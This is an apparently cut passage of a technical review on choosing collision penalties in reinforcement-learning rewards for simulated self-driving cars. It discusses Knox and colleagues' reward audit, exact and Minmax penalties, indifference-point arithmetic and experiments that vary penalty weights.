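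Sisask et al. combine a modest penalty with an early end to the drive. A car earns 0.25 points per waypoint, and the largest penalty for hitting another vehicle at 15 metres per second is 2.5 points, the value of ten waypoints. When the randomly drawn collision coefficient is at least 0.5, the collision also ends the drive, so the car can't earn points from later waypoints.

### Evidence from driving simulators

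Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) tested larger collision penalties in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*. Their simulated car had to turn left across traffic or merge onto a highway. It lost 50 points for a collision, earned 10 to 60 for finishing, with more for finishing sooner, and got nothing if it never completed the manoeuvre. When the researchers raised the collision penalty, for example to 1,000, the learned policies became too conservative and often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

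A car that finishes in 50 steps earns about 28 points. With a penalty of 50, attempting the turn is worthwhile up to a crash probability of 36 per cent, and with a penalty of 1,000, up to 2.8 per cent. Even with the larger penalty, a car that crashes in one turn out of 40 would still score better on average by attempting the turn, though nobody would allow that crash rate on a road. That penalty was already too large for the car to learn from in training, even though it was far too small to reflect what people want. Tang and colleagues then trained the car to maximise its average return over the worst share α of outcomes. Lower values of α gave fewer collisions and slower manoeuvres, but somebody still has to choose α.

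Other designers have had to prevent the same failure. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that without intervention its policy would brake to a standstill. The designers therefore set a minimum speed, low enough for the car to stop in time with gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared. Fifty metres before a stop line, the minimum is 10 metres per second, unless the speed limit is lower. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns that too small a weight on the desired speed can leave the car immobile, as can too large a collision penalty.

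In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) report results for several rewards in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. They trained each baseline with the same network design and settings and averaged the results over three runs. SAC and PPO are standard learning algorithms. Success means reaching the goal without a collision.

| Baseline and its reward | Average speed, km/h | Distance per drive, m | Success rate |
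|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC: −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 0.37 | 4.7 | 0 |
| TIRL-PPO: the same | 0.43 | 14.8 | 0 |
| LORD: penalty when the scene resembles a description of a collision | 0.17 | 45.1 | 0 |
| LORD-Speed: the same, plus a reward for speed | 18.9 | 1,783 | 0.67 |
| ASAP-RL-PPO: progress 1, overtaking 2, collision −5, off-road −3 | 1.25 | 28.1 | 0 |
| Chen-SAC: speed 1, collision −10, lane offset −2, steering −0.5 | 21.4 | 664 | 0.08 |
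| ChatScene-SAC: collision −5, harsh acceleration −0.5 in each direction, constant 0.1 | 17.7 | 1,763 | 0.73 |

The two TIRL cars learned what their reward encouraged. The reward is never positive, so a parked car that nobody hits gets the highest possible return. The best policy would be the same whether the penalty was 0.01 or 1,000. These baselines are the extreme case in which the reward accounts for safety but not progress.

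LORD and LORD-Speed make the clearest comparison because they differ only in the reward for speed. Adding this reward turned a nearly stationary car into one that succeeded two times out of three. It also raised the average speed at collision from 0.02 to 2.80 km/h, so judging by collision speed alone would favour the car that barely moved.

The other rows fit this explanation less well. ASAP-RL-PPO has a positive reward for progress and a collision penalty worth only five units of it, yet the car barely moved. Wasif and colleagues describe it as aggressive, which doesn't match their own figures. The formula they print for ChatScene-SAC has no reward for progress, yet that car drove well. Something other than the penalty weight must matter in both cases, perhaps exploration or details missing from the formulas. No two rows differ only in the penalty weight, so the table can't show at what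 weight a car stops driving.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) repeats the TIRL-SAC test and again finds that the car barely moves. The car's collision rate was low per drive (0.083) but extremely high per kilometre, because it covered so little distance. *VLM-RL* (2024) had already used the same baseline, so the repeated results test only one reward function and are weak evidence about others.

### When a large enough weight is provably enough

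Optimisation theory offers a case for large penalties. An exact penalty is one that gives the same solution as a hard limit, with a finite weight. Take a return R, a safety cost C and a cost limit d, and maximise

R − κ · max(0, C − d)

where κ is the weight. Only the excess over the limit costs anything. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the solutions match those of the limited problem whenever κ is greater than λ*, the best Lagrange multiplier. The proof assumes that R is concave and C convex in whatever the designer can vary, and that at least one choice keeps C strictly below d.

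An exact penalty can be very large without making the car more cautious than the limit requires. In the last section's example, the bold policy had a return of 100 and a cost of 10, and the cautious one had a return of 40 and no cost. With a limit of 4, the best choice is again the mixture with a return of 64, and λ* is 6. At κ = 7, the mixture scores 64, the bold policy 58 and the cautious one 40. At κ = 1,000, the mixture still scores 64 and is still the best. The plain penalty R − λC instead makes the cautious policy the best for every λ above 6.

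Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) build a driving method on this theorem in *SafeRL-Kit* and report stable training once the factor is large. They state that κ must be at least the largest multiplier. Equality isn't quite enough, because at κ = 6 the bold policy also scores 64, although it breaks the limit.

A designer generally can't apply this result to a fixed penalty, because C is the average cost over many drives and its excess over the limit can't be written as a number of points per crash. If the limit is zero, the formula does become an ordinary fixed penalty, R − κC, because C can't be negative. But then no policy has a cost strictly below the limit, so the theorem's assumption fails and a finite weight isn't guaranteed to work. Any λ above 6 works for the two policies, but if the trade-off were R = 40 + 20√C, no finite weight would bring the cost to zero. A weight of 10 would give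 a cost of 1, and a weight of 100 would give a cost of 0.01.

Even where a finite penalty weight can enforce a limit of zero collisions exactly, staying parked may be the only policy that never causes a collision. If so, the optimal policy under that penalty is not to drive.

With a small positive limit, the threshold λ* is finite but may be enormous. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that, when reward and cost are both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, λ* is at most 1/δ, where δ is how far some known policy stays below the limit. If the limit is one crash in 1,000 drives and a known policy crashes once in 2,000, the bound is 2,000. If the limit is one in a million and the known policy crashes once in two million, the bound is two million. The true threshold may be much lower, but a designer who relies on the bound chooses a weight of order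 1/p, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found very noisy.

Whether the concavity assumption holds depends on what the designer varies. It holds if the designer chooses among all random policies, because return and cost are both linear in the shares of time x(s,a) from the last section. But training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and return is generally not concave in those weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty coefficients can amplify the noise in deep reinforcement learning and make behaviour too conservative. It also notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically match the limited problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

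Control engineers face the same problem in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead. According to *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013), the penalty must exceed the largest multiplier over all feasible starting states. The designer generally doesn't know this number beforehand and treats the penalty as a tuning parameter. For a car, the starting states include every traffic situation in which a safe plan exists.

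### Calculating the penalty from the task

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, try to remove the guesswork. They look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. They call it the Minmax penalty and define it as

min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D / C }

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time until the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it. C here is the controllability, not the safety cost, and measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of different policies, there is a state in which their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

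The formula reproduces the thresholds for the three junctions in the last section. Waiting costs 0.1 points per second, so with one-second steps R_MIN is −0.1 and R_MAX is 0. If the only choice is between going now and waiting, the penalties come out as follows:

- quiet junction: 0.1 × 5 / 0.0001 = 5,000
- busy junction: 0.1 × 120 / 0.0001 = 120,000
- saturated junction: 0.1 × 200 / 0.0002 = 100,000

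At the saturated junction, however, any penalty above 100,000 makes the car wait until time runs out. This counts as safe under ROSARL's definition, which requires only that the chance of a collision be as low as possible. If one car has to handle all three junctions, the formula combines the longest wait with the smallest difference in risk and gives a penalty of 200,000, so the car never turns at the saturated junction.

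According to the theorem's second half, any smaller penalty gives an unsafe policy whatever the rewards are. This can't be right in general, because if the safest route also earns the most reward, the car takes it without any penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues themselves report a case in which a smaller penalty was enough. The Minmax penalty is therefore better understood as a sufficient penalty, but not always the smallest one that works.

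Several of the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in traffic. It assumes that future reward isn't discounted, but most driving studies discount it. It considers only policies that are sure to end the task, so the task needs a time limit in case the car parks and never moves. Every unsafe state must also end the task, which suits a crash but not a near miss, and all unsafe states count as equally bad. Most seriously, C must be above zero. Read literally, the definition makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally safe everywhere, such as two that differ only in driving at 30 or 31 km/h on an empty road. Ignoring such pairs doesn't help much, because speeds and gaps are continuous, so the remaining differences in safety can be arbitrarily small, and the required penalty then grows without limit.

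The practical algorithm avoids calculating C and D. It tracks the lowest and highest estimates of future reward so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty, in effect assuming C = 1. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training, much as Knox and colleagues recommend, but its growth is not tied to the car's skill. It also cannot shrink, so one badly wrong estimate may inflate it for the rest of training. Further crashes can raise it more, which is a problem because other drivers sometimes hit the car when it is not at fault.

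Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with lava and in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot drives to a goal around obstacles. In the grid world, they compared it with fixed penalties between 0 and 5. As expected, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the agent's moves became less predictable. In the harder Safety Gym task, the method failed much less often than an unconstrained learner and two constrained ones, but it also earned less reward. It was very risk-averse and took wide detours around hazards. Neither environment had other drivers for a wide detour to obstruct.

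## What do the penalties in published driving studies imply, and how were they chosen?

In most published driving studies, the collision penalty is so small that a car often scores higher by setting off and crashing than by never setting off. This is the opposite of the problem in the last section.

The main evidence is an audit by Knox and colleagues (preprint 2021, journal version 2023). They reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine-learning venue and several from specialist driving venues. They studied ten of these closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. A collision appears to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, which leaves nine reward functions to test.

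### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The first test compares two drives. In one, the car drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Let G be the return of a whole drive, without discounting. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone with a stake in the car would rather leave it parked than send it to a certain collision, so a sound reward function has to satisfy

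G(crash) < G(parked)

Seven of the nine reward functions fail this test. The first four columns below come from the audit. The last column gives the collision penalty at which the two drives would score the same if nothing else changed.

| Task | Collision penalty | Return for crashing halfway | Return for staying parked | Penalty needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (the paper that introduced CARLA) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 501 |
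| City driving (CIRL) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 17,000 |
| City driving with a target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 | 575 |
| City driving with a separate planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 3,936 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 | 662 |
| Highway | 10 | about 670 | 0 | about 680 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 532,980 |

Knox and colleagues note that road-safety standards don't apply to the racing game. In the other six tasks, the penalty would have to be at least 60 times larger to make the crash as bad as staying parked.

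The car keeps whatever it earned before the crash, and that is usually much more than it loses. In CIRL, it earns 600 points for every second at 60 km/h. It loses 100 points for hitting another vehicle and 1,000 for a second in the opposite lane, so two seconds of normal driving make up for both. The roundabout and the separate planner have another fault, because they also penalise the car for standing still. At the roundabout, the car loses 50 points if it waits until the time limit, but 11 if it leaves the lane and crashes at once. With the separate planner, it loses 50 points for either running out of time or colliding.

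These returns depend on assumptions, including the one-kilometre route that Knox and colleagues assumed for five of the seven tasks. They invite readers to try other values and expect the conclusions to hold. In CIRL, at least, the route could be much shorter, because driving for two seconds and then crashing already scores higher than staying parked.

They also left out discounting, but including it would not help these reward functions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, the penalty for a crash 30 seconds away shrinks to 5 per cent of its full value, while the reward for the first few seconds of driving keeps most of its value.

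### How much collision risk is acceptable?

The other two reward functions rate a certain crash below staying parked, but a real drive only carries some chance of a crash. The second test finds the indifference point, the collision probability q at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = (1 − q) · G(success) + q · G(crash)

Solving for q gives

q = (G(success) − G(parked)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

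Knox and colleagues write the same equation in terms of the probability of success, p = 1 − q. At any collision risk below q, driving scores higher than staying parked under the reward function.

One of the two reward functions comes from a study of intersections where the car can't see all the oncoming traffic. The car loses 10 points for a collision, earns 1 for getting across and loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds and returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting for the full 20 seconds returns −1. Crossing therefore scores higher on average than waiting as long as the chance of a crash is below 1.8 / 10.9, which is 16.5 per cent or about one in six.

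The other comes from LeTS-Drive, a method for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty is 1,000 · (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Knox and colleagues used the car's average speed of about 1.35 metres per second, which gives a penalty of about 2,330 points. A successful drive returns −31 and standing still for 120 seconds returns −120, so the indifference point is 3.8 per cent, or one crash in 26 drives. (The crash return printed in the audit, −515.71, omits the speed term, but the final result includes it.)

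To compare these figures with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into kilometres per collision. For every drive that ends in a crash, there are (1 − q)/q successful ones. Each successful drive covers the whole route, of length L, and the crash drive covers half of it. The distance per collision is therefore

((1 − q)/q + 0.5) · L

The intersection crossing is about 20 metres long, which gives 5.56 × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision. The LeTS-Drive route is 40 metres long, which gives 1.02 km per collision.

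The human figures come from police-reported collisions in the United States. In those data, drivers aged 50 to 60 travel furthest per collision and those aged 16 and 17 travel the shortest distance. To estimate the crash rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, Knox and colleagues multiplied that age group's rate by 37, which another study had estimated as the increase in risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. Under LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable. Working backwards gives about 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and about 75,000 km for a sober one.

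Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is very rough. Police reports miss many small knocks that a simulator counts as collisions. They also cover every kind of road, including long stretches much easier than 20 metres of a busy intersection. But even if these differences made the human crash rate 100 times too low, a car that crashes 20 times as often as the drunk teenager would still be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's penalties.

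The indifference point also depends on how much the car loses by standing still. In the intersection study, the time limit is 20 seconds when the view is clear and 60 seconds when it is blocked. Changing only the limit from 20 to 60 seconds, with the collision penalty still 10, makes waiting return −3 and raises the indifference point from 16.5 to 35 per cent. In LeTS-Drive, parking loses 120 points only because the audit ends the drive after 120 seconds. If parking lost no points, even a successful drive would score lower than staying parked, and no collision risk would be acceptable.

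A trained car may crash less often than a high indifference point suggests, because in both studies a successful drive scores much higher than a crash, so training still favours policies that crash less. The small penalty matters more once the car drives fairly well. In the intersection study, a car that crashes once in 1,000 crossings could halve that risk by waiting a little longer. Halving it gains an average of 0.0005 × 10.9, or about 0.005 points, while each second of waiting loses 0.05 points. The extra caution therefore raises the score only if it takes no more than about a tenth of a second. With the LeTS-Drive reward, the same improvement would justify waiting just over a second.

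The intersection study would have to raise its collision penalty from 10 points to about 180,000 to require driving as safe as the drunk teenager's, and to nearly 7 million to require driving as safe as a sober teenager's. Penalties this large can keep an agent parked early in training and make training very noisy.

### What else the audit found

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for any reward function, including the two tests above. One of the others looks for trial-and-error design, discussed below. The remaining five gave these results:

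- **Reward shaping.** Designers often add points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this. Eight of those were among the ten studied closely, and none of the eight separated these hints from the outcomes that the designers wanted.
- **Loopholes.** A badly designed reward can let a car earn endless progress points by driving in circles. The audit found nothing so drastic, but the racing car kept to the middle of the track even when another line was better, because its reward encouraged that.
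- **Missing terms.** All ten reward functions lacked at least one of eight things that matter in driving, such as fuel use or the passenger's experience.
- **Overlapping terms.** Two terms can penalise the same harm. For instance, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count the damage to the car. A designer who raises one of them may not notice how much the other already contributes.
- **Incomplete descriptions.** Nine of the ten papers failed this check because of the missing details mentioned earlier.

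Reward shaping makes a collision penalty harder to set, because the penalty has to outweigh the shaping terms as well as the reward for progress. The reward function in one paper penalises every lane change, even one that moves the car away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues apply eight checks to reward functions. They treat failing any of five as a fault in the reward function, and failing the other three, which look for overlapping terms, trial-and-error design and an incomplete description, only as a warning.

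### How the designers chose their numbers

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a sum of terms, trained a policy and watched how it drove, then changed the terms or their weights and retrained until they were satisfied. None reported deriving the collision penalty from an acceptable crash rate.

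A penalty chosen this way may suit only the conditions of the trials. Suppose an engineer tries penalties of 20 and 100, with a million training steps for each. At 100, the car still drives poorly after a million steps and has learned to stand still, so the engineer chooses 20 and trains the final car for ten million steps. The car might also have driven well at 100 with that much training, but the engineer never tests this. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final policy for longer than the trial ones.

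The choice of penalty also depends on the learning algorithm. An algorithm that explores more might have learned within a million steps to drive rather than stand still, and the engineer would then have kept the penalty of 100. If the engineer later compares several algorithms on the same reward, the one it was tuned for has an unfair advantage.

This may partly explain an odd result in the last section. When Wasif, Moore and colleagues retrained published rewards with one network design and one set of training settings, two rewards that encourage speed or progress gave success rates of only 0 and 8 per cent. Perhaps those rewards worked only with the algorithms and settings their designers had chosen them for. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't vary the training settings for each reward.

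Tuning can also fit the penalty to one test route or traffic density, as with the weight of 5 in the earlier example. That weight produced bold driving in light traffic and cautious driving in heavy traffic.

Trial and error is a poor way to set a collision penalty because crashes are rare. If a car crashes once in 10,000 drives, an engineer who watches 100 drives has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no crash. If the car is ten times as dangerous, the chance is still about 90 per cent. The engineer can easily see whether the car moves, keeps its lane and brakes smoothly, and will tend to adjust the weights until those things look right. Trial and error can still catch obvious faults. Knox and colleagues think it may explain why they found no disastrous loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward.

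Knox and colleagues also object in principle to tuning rewards by trial and error. They argue that a reward function defines good driving, so designers shouldn't change it merely because one algorithm has trouble learning from it. They accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune temporary learning aids, as long as these stay separate from the definition of good driving. They may also correct that definition after watching the car, for instance if it brakes safely but so late that it frightens passengers. In 2023, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of tuning rewards by trial and error.

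### Can a small penalty be justified as a learning aid?

A realistic collision penalty can lead a car early in training to stay parked, and designers could cite this to defend their small penalties. Knox and colleagues respond with the remedy described in the last section, which is to start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The final reward therefore does not include the small penalty.

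Their reply is sound in principle, but no study in the audit had tried it with a realistic penalty. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward function that passes the first three checks. In the intersection study, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 just to match the drunk teenager, and the designer would have to decide when to raise it and how fast.

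### Has practice changed since the audit?

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues shows little change. Besides the plain sums and hand-tuned weights described earlier, it finds that designers have no intuitive guide to balancing safety against the other aims. None of the rewards it covers adjusts to the driving context, such as the weather or road type. It also finds no published way of validating a reward function except the checks from the audit. At least seven of the papers it covers are also among the 19 in the audit, so its evidence is only partly independent.

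Abouelazm and colleagues say the checks are hard to carry out by hand because nobody can list every way a reward might encourage bad driving. This is a fair objection to the search for loopholes, but it applies less to the two tests of collision risk, which need only three returns and a line of arithmetic.

They also describe alternatives to weights. One is a strict order of priorities, in which the car considers its aims one at a time. In one of the papers they cover, the aims are correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. This removes the weights, but the designer has to tune a threshold for each aim by hand. Another is a rulebook, which ranks the rules for a drive and lets the car break a lower-ranked rule to keep a higher-ranked one. They report that planners have used rulebooks successfully, and suggest rulebooks as a basis for better rewards.

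*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) is a later and larger review, with more on algorithms than on penalties. It covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. More than 80 per cent of them rely on model-free methods, which learn from experience without building a model of how traffic behaves. The review lists sparse rewards, which give the car feedback only rarely, as one of the problems that persist. Designers therefore still have a reason to add more frequent feedback to the reward, but this doesn't show whether their collision penalties have become stricter.

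Individual rewards can still be put through the same test. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a car on recorded traffic from six American cities. It earns 25 points for arriving, and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. A parked car scores 0. If we ignore the other terms, the indifference point for hitting a vehicle is

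25 / (25 + 10) = 71 per cent

and for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist it is 25 / 40, or 62.5 per cent. By this measure, the reward is much more lenient than the two that passed the first test in the audit.

The other terms make this reward even more lenient. The car earns up to 0.7 points for each planned time step at its desired speed, plus a little for progress. If a planned step lasts a tenth of a second, like a step of the simulator, the car earns 14 points in two seconds at that speed. If it then hits another vehicle, it finishes with about 4 points, more than the parked car. After three seconds at that speed, it finishes with more points than the parked car even if it hits a cyclist. So this reward also fails the first test, unless jerky driving has already lost the car several points.

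The reward that Selim, Cipriani and Johansson published in October 2026 is no stricter by this measure. It gives −5 for a path with a collision and about 27.5 for 3.2 seconds of faultless driving. Driving scores higher on average than staying parked, which scores 0, until the collision risk reaches about 85 per cent. That threshold rises to about 95 per cent if the faultless driving continues without end and returns 100.

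Li and Okhrin don't rely on the reward alone for safety. They also set a limit on a separate safety cost, which combines the estimated probability of a collision with the harm it would do. They tried limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0, and tested the trained cars in 75 recorded scenarios that they had held back from training. To compare the cars, they measured the risk to other road users, again as probability times harm:

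| What the car learned from | Average risk to others |
|---|---|
| The reward alone | 0.40 |
| The reward with the safety cost as a penalty | 0.16 |
| The reward with a cost limit of 0.6, full method | 0.07 |
| The same limit, without extra practice on rare dangerous moments | 0.17 |
| The same limit, without a memory of earlier time steps | 0.21 |

The car that learned from the reward alone was the most dangerous, and it crashed in two of the four scenarios that Li and Okhrin describe in detail. In one, it had the right of way but failed to slow down for a vehicle turning left across its path. The limit alone can't explain all of the improvement, because both reduced versions of the method did slightly worse than the car with a simple penalty. The results also varied widely between scenarios, so the small differences among those three cars may not mean much.

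## How sharply does a learned driver change when the penalty changes?

In theory, a learned policy stays the same under most changes in the penalty weight and switches abruptly at certain values. The cleanest test varies only the weight and repeats the training several times at each value, because two runs with identical settings can produce different drivers. Four driving experiments come close to this design, but each lacks part of it. Another experiment, on simulated robots, varies the weight in finer steps.

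### A tuned reward in changed traffic

A 2022 study of automated merging used a reward designed by hand to make a car merge safely and efficiently in one traffic environment. When the researchers kept the road and the reward the same but varied how likely other drivers were to cooperate and how they did so, the reward could fail to produce the best behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning, with a simple reward and a separate safety cost, stayed safe and efficient without tuning of the reward's parameters.

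A likely reason, as with the quiet and busy junctions, is that a longer wait takes a larger penalty to justify. If a vehicle passes every 3 seconds until a driver opens a gap, the average wait is 3.75 seconds when 80 per cent of drivers cooperate and 15 seconds when 20 per cent do. For the same collision risk, the penalty must then be four times as large to make the car wait, so a penalty tuned where most drivers cooperate may be too small where few do.

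The merging experiment is evidence that how well a penalty works can depend on the traffic its designer tuned it for. It doesn't show that behaviour changes sharply with the penalty's weight, because the researchers changed the traffic and not the reward. The experiment also compared a reward tuned once with a constrained method that adjusts its own multiplier. A designer might have matched that method, but only by retuning the reward for each kind of traffic.

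### Seven weightings at a pedestrian crossing

In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did change the weights. They trained models of a car turning right and a pedestrian crossing its path, first on 336 recorded near-collisions and then in the CARLA simulator. A collision scores −200, reaching the goal scores 100, and a third term penalises unrealistic speeds. The weights on these three terms add up to 1.

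The table orders their results by how many goal rewards one collision cancels out, which is (200 × collision weight) / (100 × goal weight). The path errors are the average and final distances between the learned and recorded paths.

| Weighting | Collision / goal / speed weight | Goal rewards per collision | Collisions | Goals reached | Average path error | Final path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
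| Goal and speed | 0.10 / 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.44 | 23.5% | 77.9% | 0.248 m | 0.491 m |
| Mostly goal | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.67 | 21.7% | 78.6% | 0.231 m | 0.458 m |
| Equal | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 2 | 18.4% | 71.2% | 0.214 m | 0.423 m |
| Mostly speed | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.60 | 2 | 15.3% | 72.8% | 0.196 m | 0.389 m |
| Safety and goal | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 | 2 | 13.8% | 76.4% | 0.179 m | 0.354 m |
| Mostly safety | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 6 | 12.1% | 74.3% | 0.187 m | 0.371 m |
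| Safety and speed | 0.45 / 0.10 / 0.45 | 9 | 11.2% | 73.1% | 0.163 m | 0.321 m |
| Adaptive | varies during training | varies | 8.3% | 81.2% | 0.072 m | 0.142 m |

The driver's behaviour changes gradually as the fixed weights change. From the top row to the seventh, the weight on collisions grows 20-fold relative to the weight on reaching the goal, and the collision rate falls by about half. If the effect is even across the range, each doubling of the relative weight removes about 16 per cent of the collisions. The share of goals reached varies by only 7.4 percentage points, with no clear trend, and the car does not suddenly stop driving at any setting.

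The car kept moving under the safety-and-speed weighting, even though standing still would have scored better on collisions and goals. A collision subtracts 90 points and reaching a goal adds 10, so at the measured rates the average encounter scores −2.8 on those two terms, while standing still would score zero. Two features of the experiment may explain this. The learned policy had started from recorded human behaviour, and it took over from CARLA's autopilot only when a collision was less than 5 seconds away, so it never had to decide whether to set off.

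Across the three rows in which a collision cancels two goal rewards, the collision rate runs from 13.8 to 18.4 per cent, so other things must also affect the result. That difference is more than a third of the whole range among the fixed weightings. The speed weight doesn't explain it in any simple way, since the middle speed weight has the highest collision rate. It may be noise, because Pu and colleagues give one figure for each weighting and no spread between training runs.

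Imperfect training probably contributes too. The policy trained with safety-and-goal weights has fewer collisions and reaches more goals than the policy trained with equal weights. Under the equal weights, it would score about 16 points on the collision and goal terms, compared with about 11 for the equal-weights policy. Training with equal weights therefore missed a better policy that the same network could represent, unless the speed term reverses the order, which is unlikely because the safety-and-goal policy has smaller path errors. The adaptive scheme has fewer collisions and reaches more goals than every fixed weighting. By the same reasoning, its advantage can't come only from a better balance between safety and progress, so it must also have helped the car learn.

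### One penalty against a multiplier

Experiments in the MetaDrive simulator compared a penalty in the reward with a Lagrange multiplier, using the same two standard learning algorithms for both. The roads had obstacles such as broken-down vehicles and traffic cones, and a crash added to the safety cost but didn't end the drive. The penalty version subtracted that cost from the car's reward. In the other version, the algorithm adjusted the multiplier to bring the cost per drive down to a limit of 1. Each car trained for 500,000 steps, with five runs per method, and then drove on maps it had not seen.

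| Algorithm and method | Reward | Safety cost per drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty in the reward | 327 ± 7 | 3.38 ± 0.60 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |
| SAC, adjusted multiplier | 324 ± 14 | 1.90 ± 0.44 | 0.71 ± 0.10 |
| PPO, penalty in the reward | 197 ± 16 | 3.33 ± 0.68 | 0.21 ± 0.05 |
| PPO, adjusted multiplier | 270 ± 23 | 1.82 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.11 |

With SAC, the multiplier cut the safety cost by 44 per cent and barely reduced the reward. If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, the difference in cost is more than four times its standard error, so five runs are enough to establish it. The drop in success rate from 80 to 71 per cent is less than twice its standard error and could be chance.

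With PPO, the multiplier improved every measure. A heavier penalty should normally reduce the car's reward somewhat, so the PPO car with the fixed penalty was probably still far from the best policy for its reward. Switching from PPO to SAC raised the fixed-penalty car's success rate from 21 to 80 per cent, with hardly any change in safety cost. This effect on success was much larger than that of any weighting in the pedestrian experiment, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

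No method met the limit of 1 on the unseen maps. PPO cars trained on only a few maps had high safety costs on new maps even when their training costs were low, whether they had learned from a penalty or a multiplier. An engineer who checked a penalty only on the training maps would have missed this problem.

Because the experiment includes only one fixed penalty, it can't show how sharply the car's behaviour changes with the penalty. A penalty twice as large might have matched the multiplier with SAC, or it might have made the car too cautious.

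### One network, many penalties

A designer can also train one policy for a whole range of penalties. In the self-play training of Sisask et al., each car gets a random collision coefficient between 0 and 1 and a similar coefficient for hitting the edge of the road. The network receives both as inputs, so it can learn to drive boldly when they are low and carefully when they are high. After training, comparing cars with different coefficients replaces a weight sweep, which would need a separate training run for each value.

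They took the approach from Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that they say averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. That figure suggests random penalties need not prevent safe driving, but an average doesn't show how behaviour varied with the penalty.

Sisask et al. measured the variation over the last tenth of one training run. Cars with a low road-edge coefficient hit the edge more often, but the rate was level above 0.25, so quadrupling the coefficient from 0.25 to 1 had no visible effect. At 10 metres per second, a car with a coefficient of 0.25 loses 0.5 points for hitting the edge, which equals the reward for two waypoints. Once the penalty was that large, the cars apparently had little to gain from risking it.

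The level stretch is more surprising because hitting the edge, like a collision, also ends the drive when the coefficient is 0.5 or more. The true penalty for hitting the edge therefore jumps at 0.5, but the measured rate does not jump there.

Collisions between cars depend on both drivers. At least one car had a collision coefficient below 0.1 in 49 per cent of collisions, and both did in 8 per cent. Since the coefficients are uniformly distributed, about 18 per cent of pairs should have exactly one coefficient below 0.1, and 1 per cent should have two. These figures imply that a pair with one such coefficient collides about 3.6 times as often as a pair with none, and a pair with two about 13 times as often. When one car had a low coefficient, the other car's coefficient made little difference.

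In traffic with other learning cars, the same reduction in a penalty's weight can look mild in one test and severe in another, depending on how many cars it applies to. If only one car gets the lower penalty, the others partly make up for its riskier driving by avoiding it. Collisions rise much more when every car gets the lower penalty, because this avoidance weakens.

Single decisions can switch sharply even when the average stays flat or changes gradually. At the quiet junction in the earlier example, the car changes from going to waiting when the penalty passes 5,000, and at the busy one when it passes 120,000. A city has thousands of junctions with different thresholds, so the average over all of them can change smoothly even though the decision at each one switches abruptly. The self-play figures combine results from across a 436-kilometre road network. Using a single neural network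 for all coefficients may also smooth out differences that separately trained policies would show. With only one run, we can't tell how much of the pattern would recur.

### A finer sweep on simulated robots

The most detailed sweep used simulated robots rather than cars. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained robots on eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21 per cent larger than the one before. Each multiplier had ten training runs of 35 million steps. In four of the tasks, a small robot moves around a flat surface while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a robot with joints runs as fast as it can under a speed limit.

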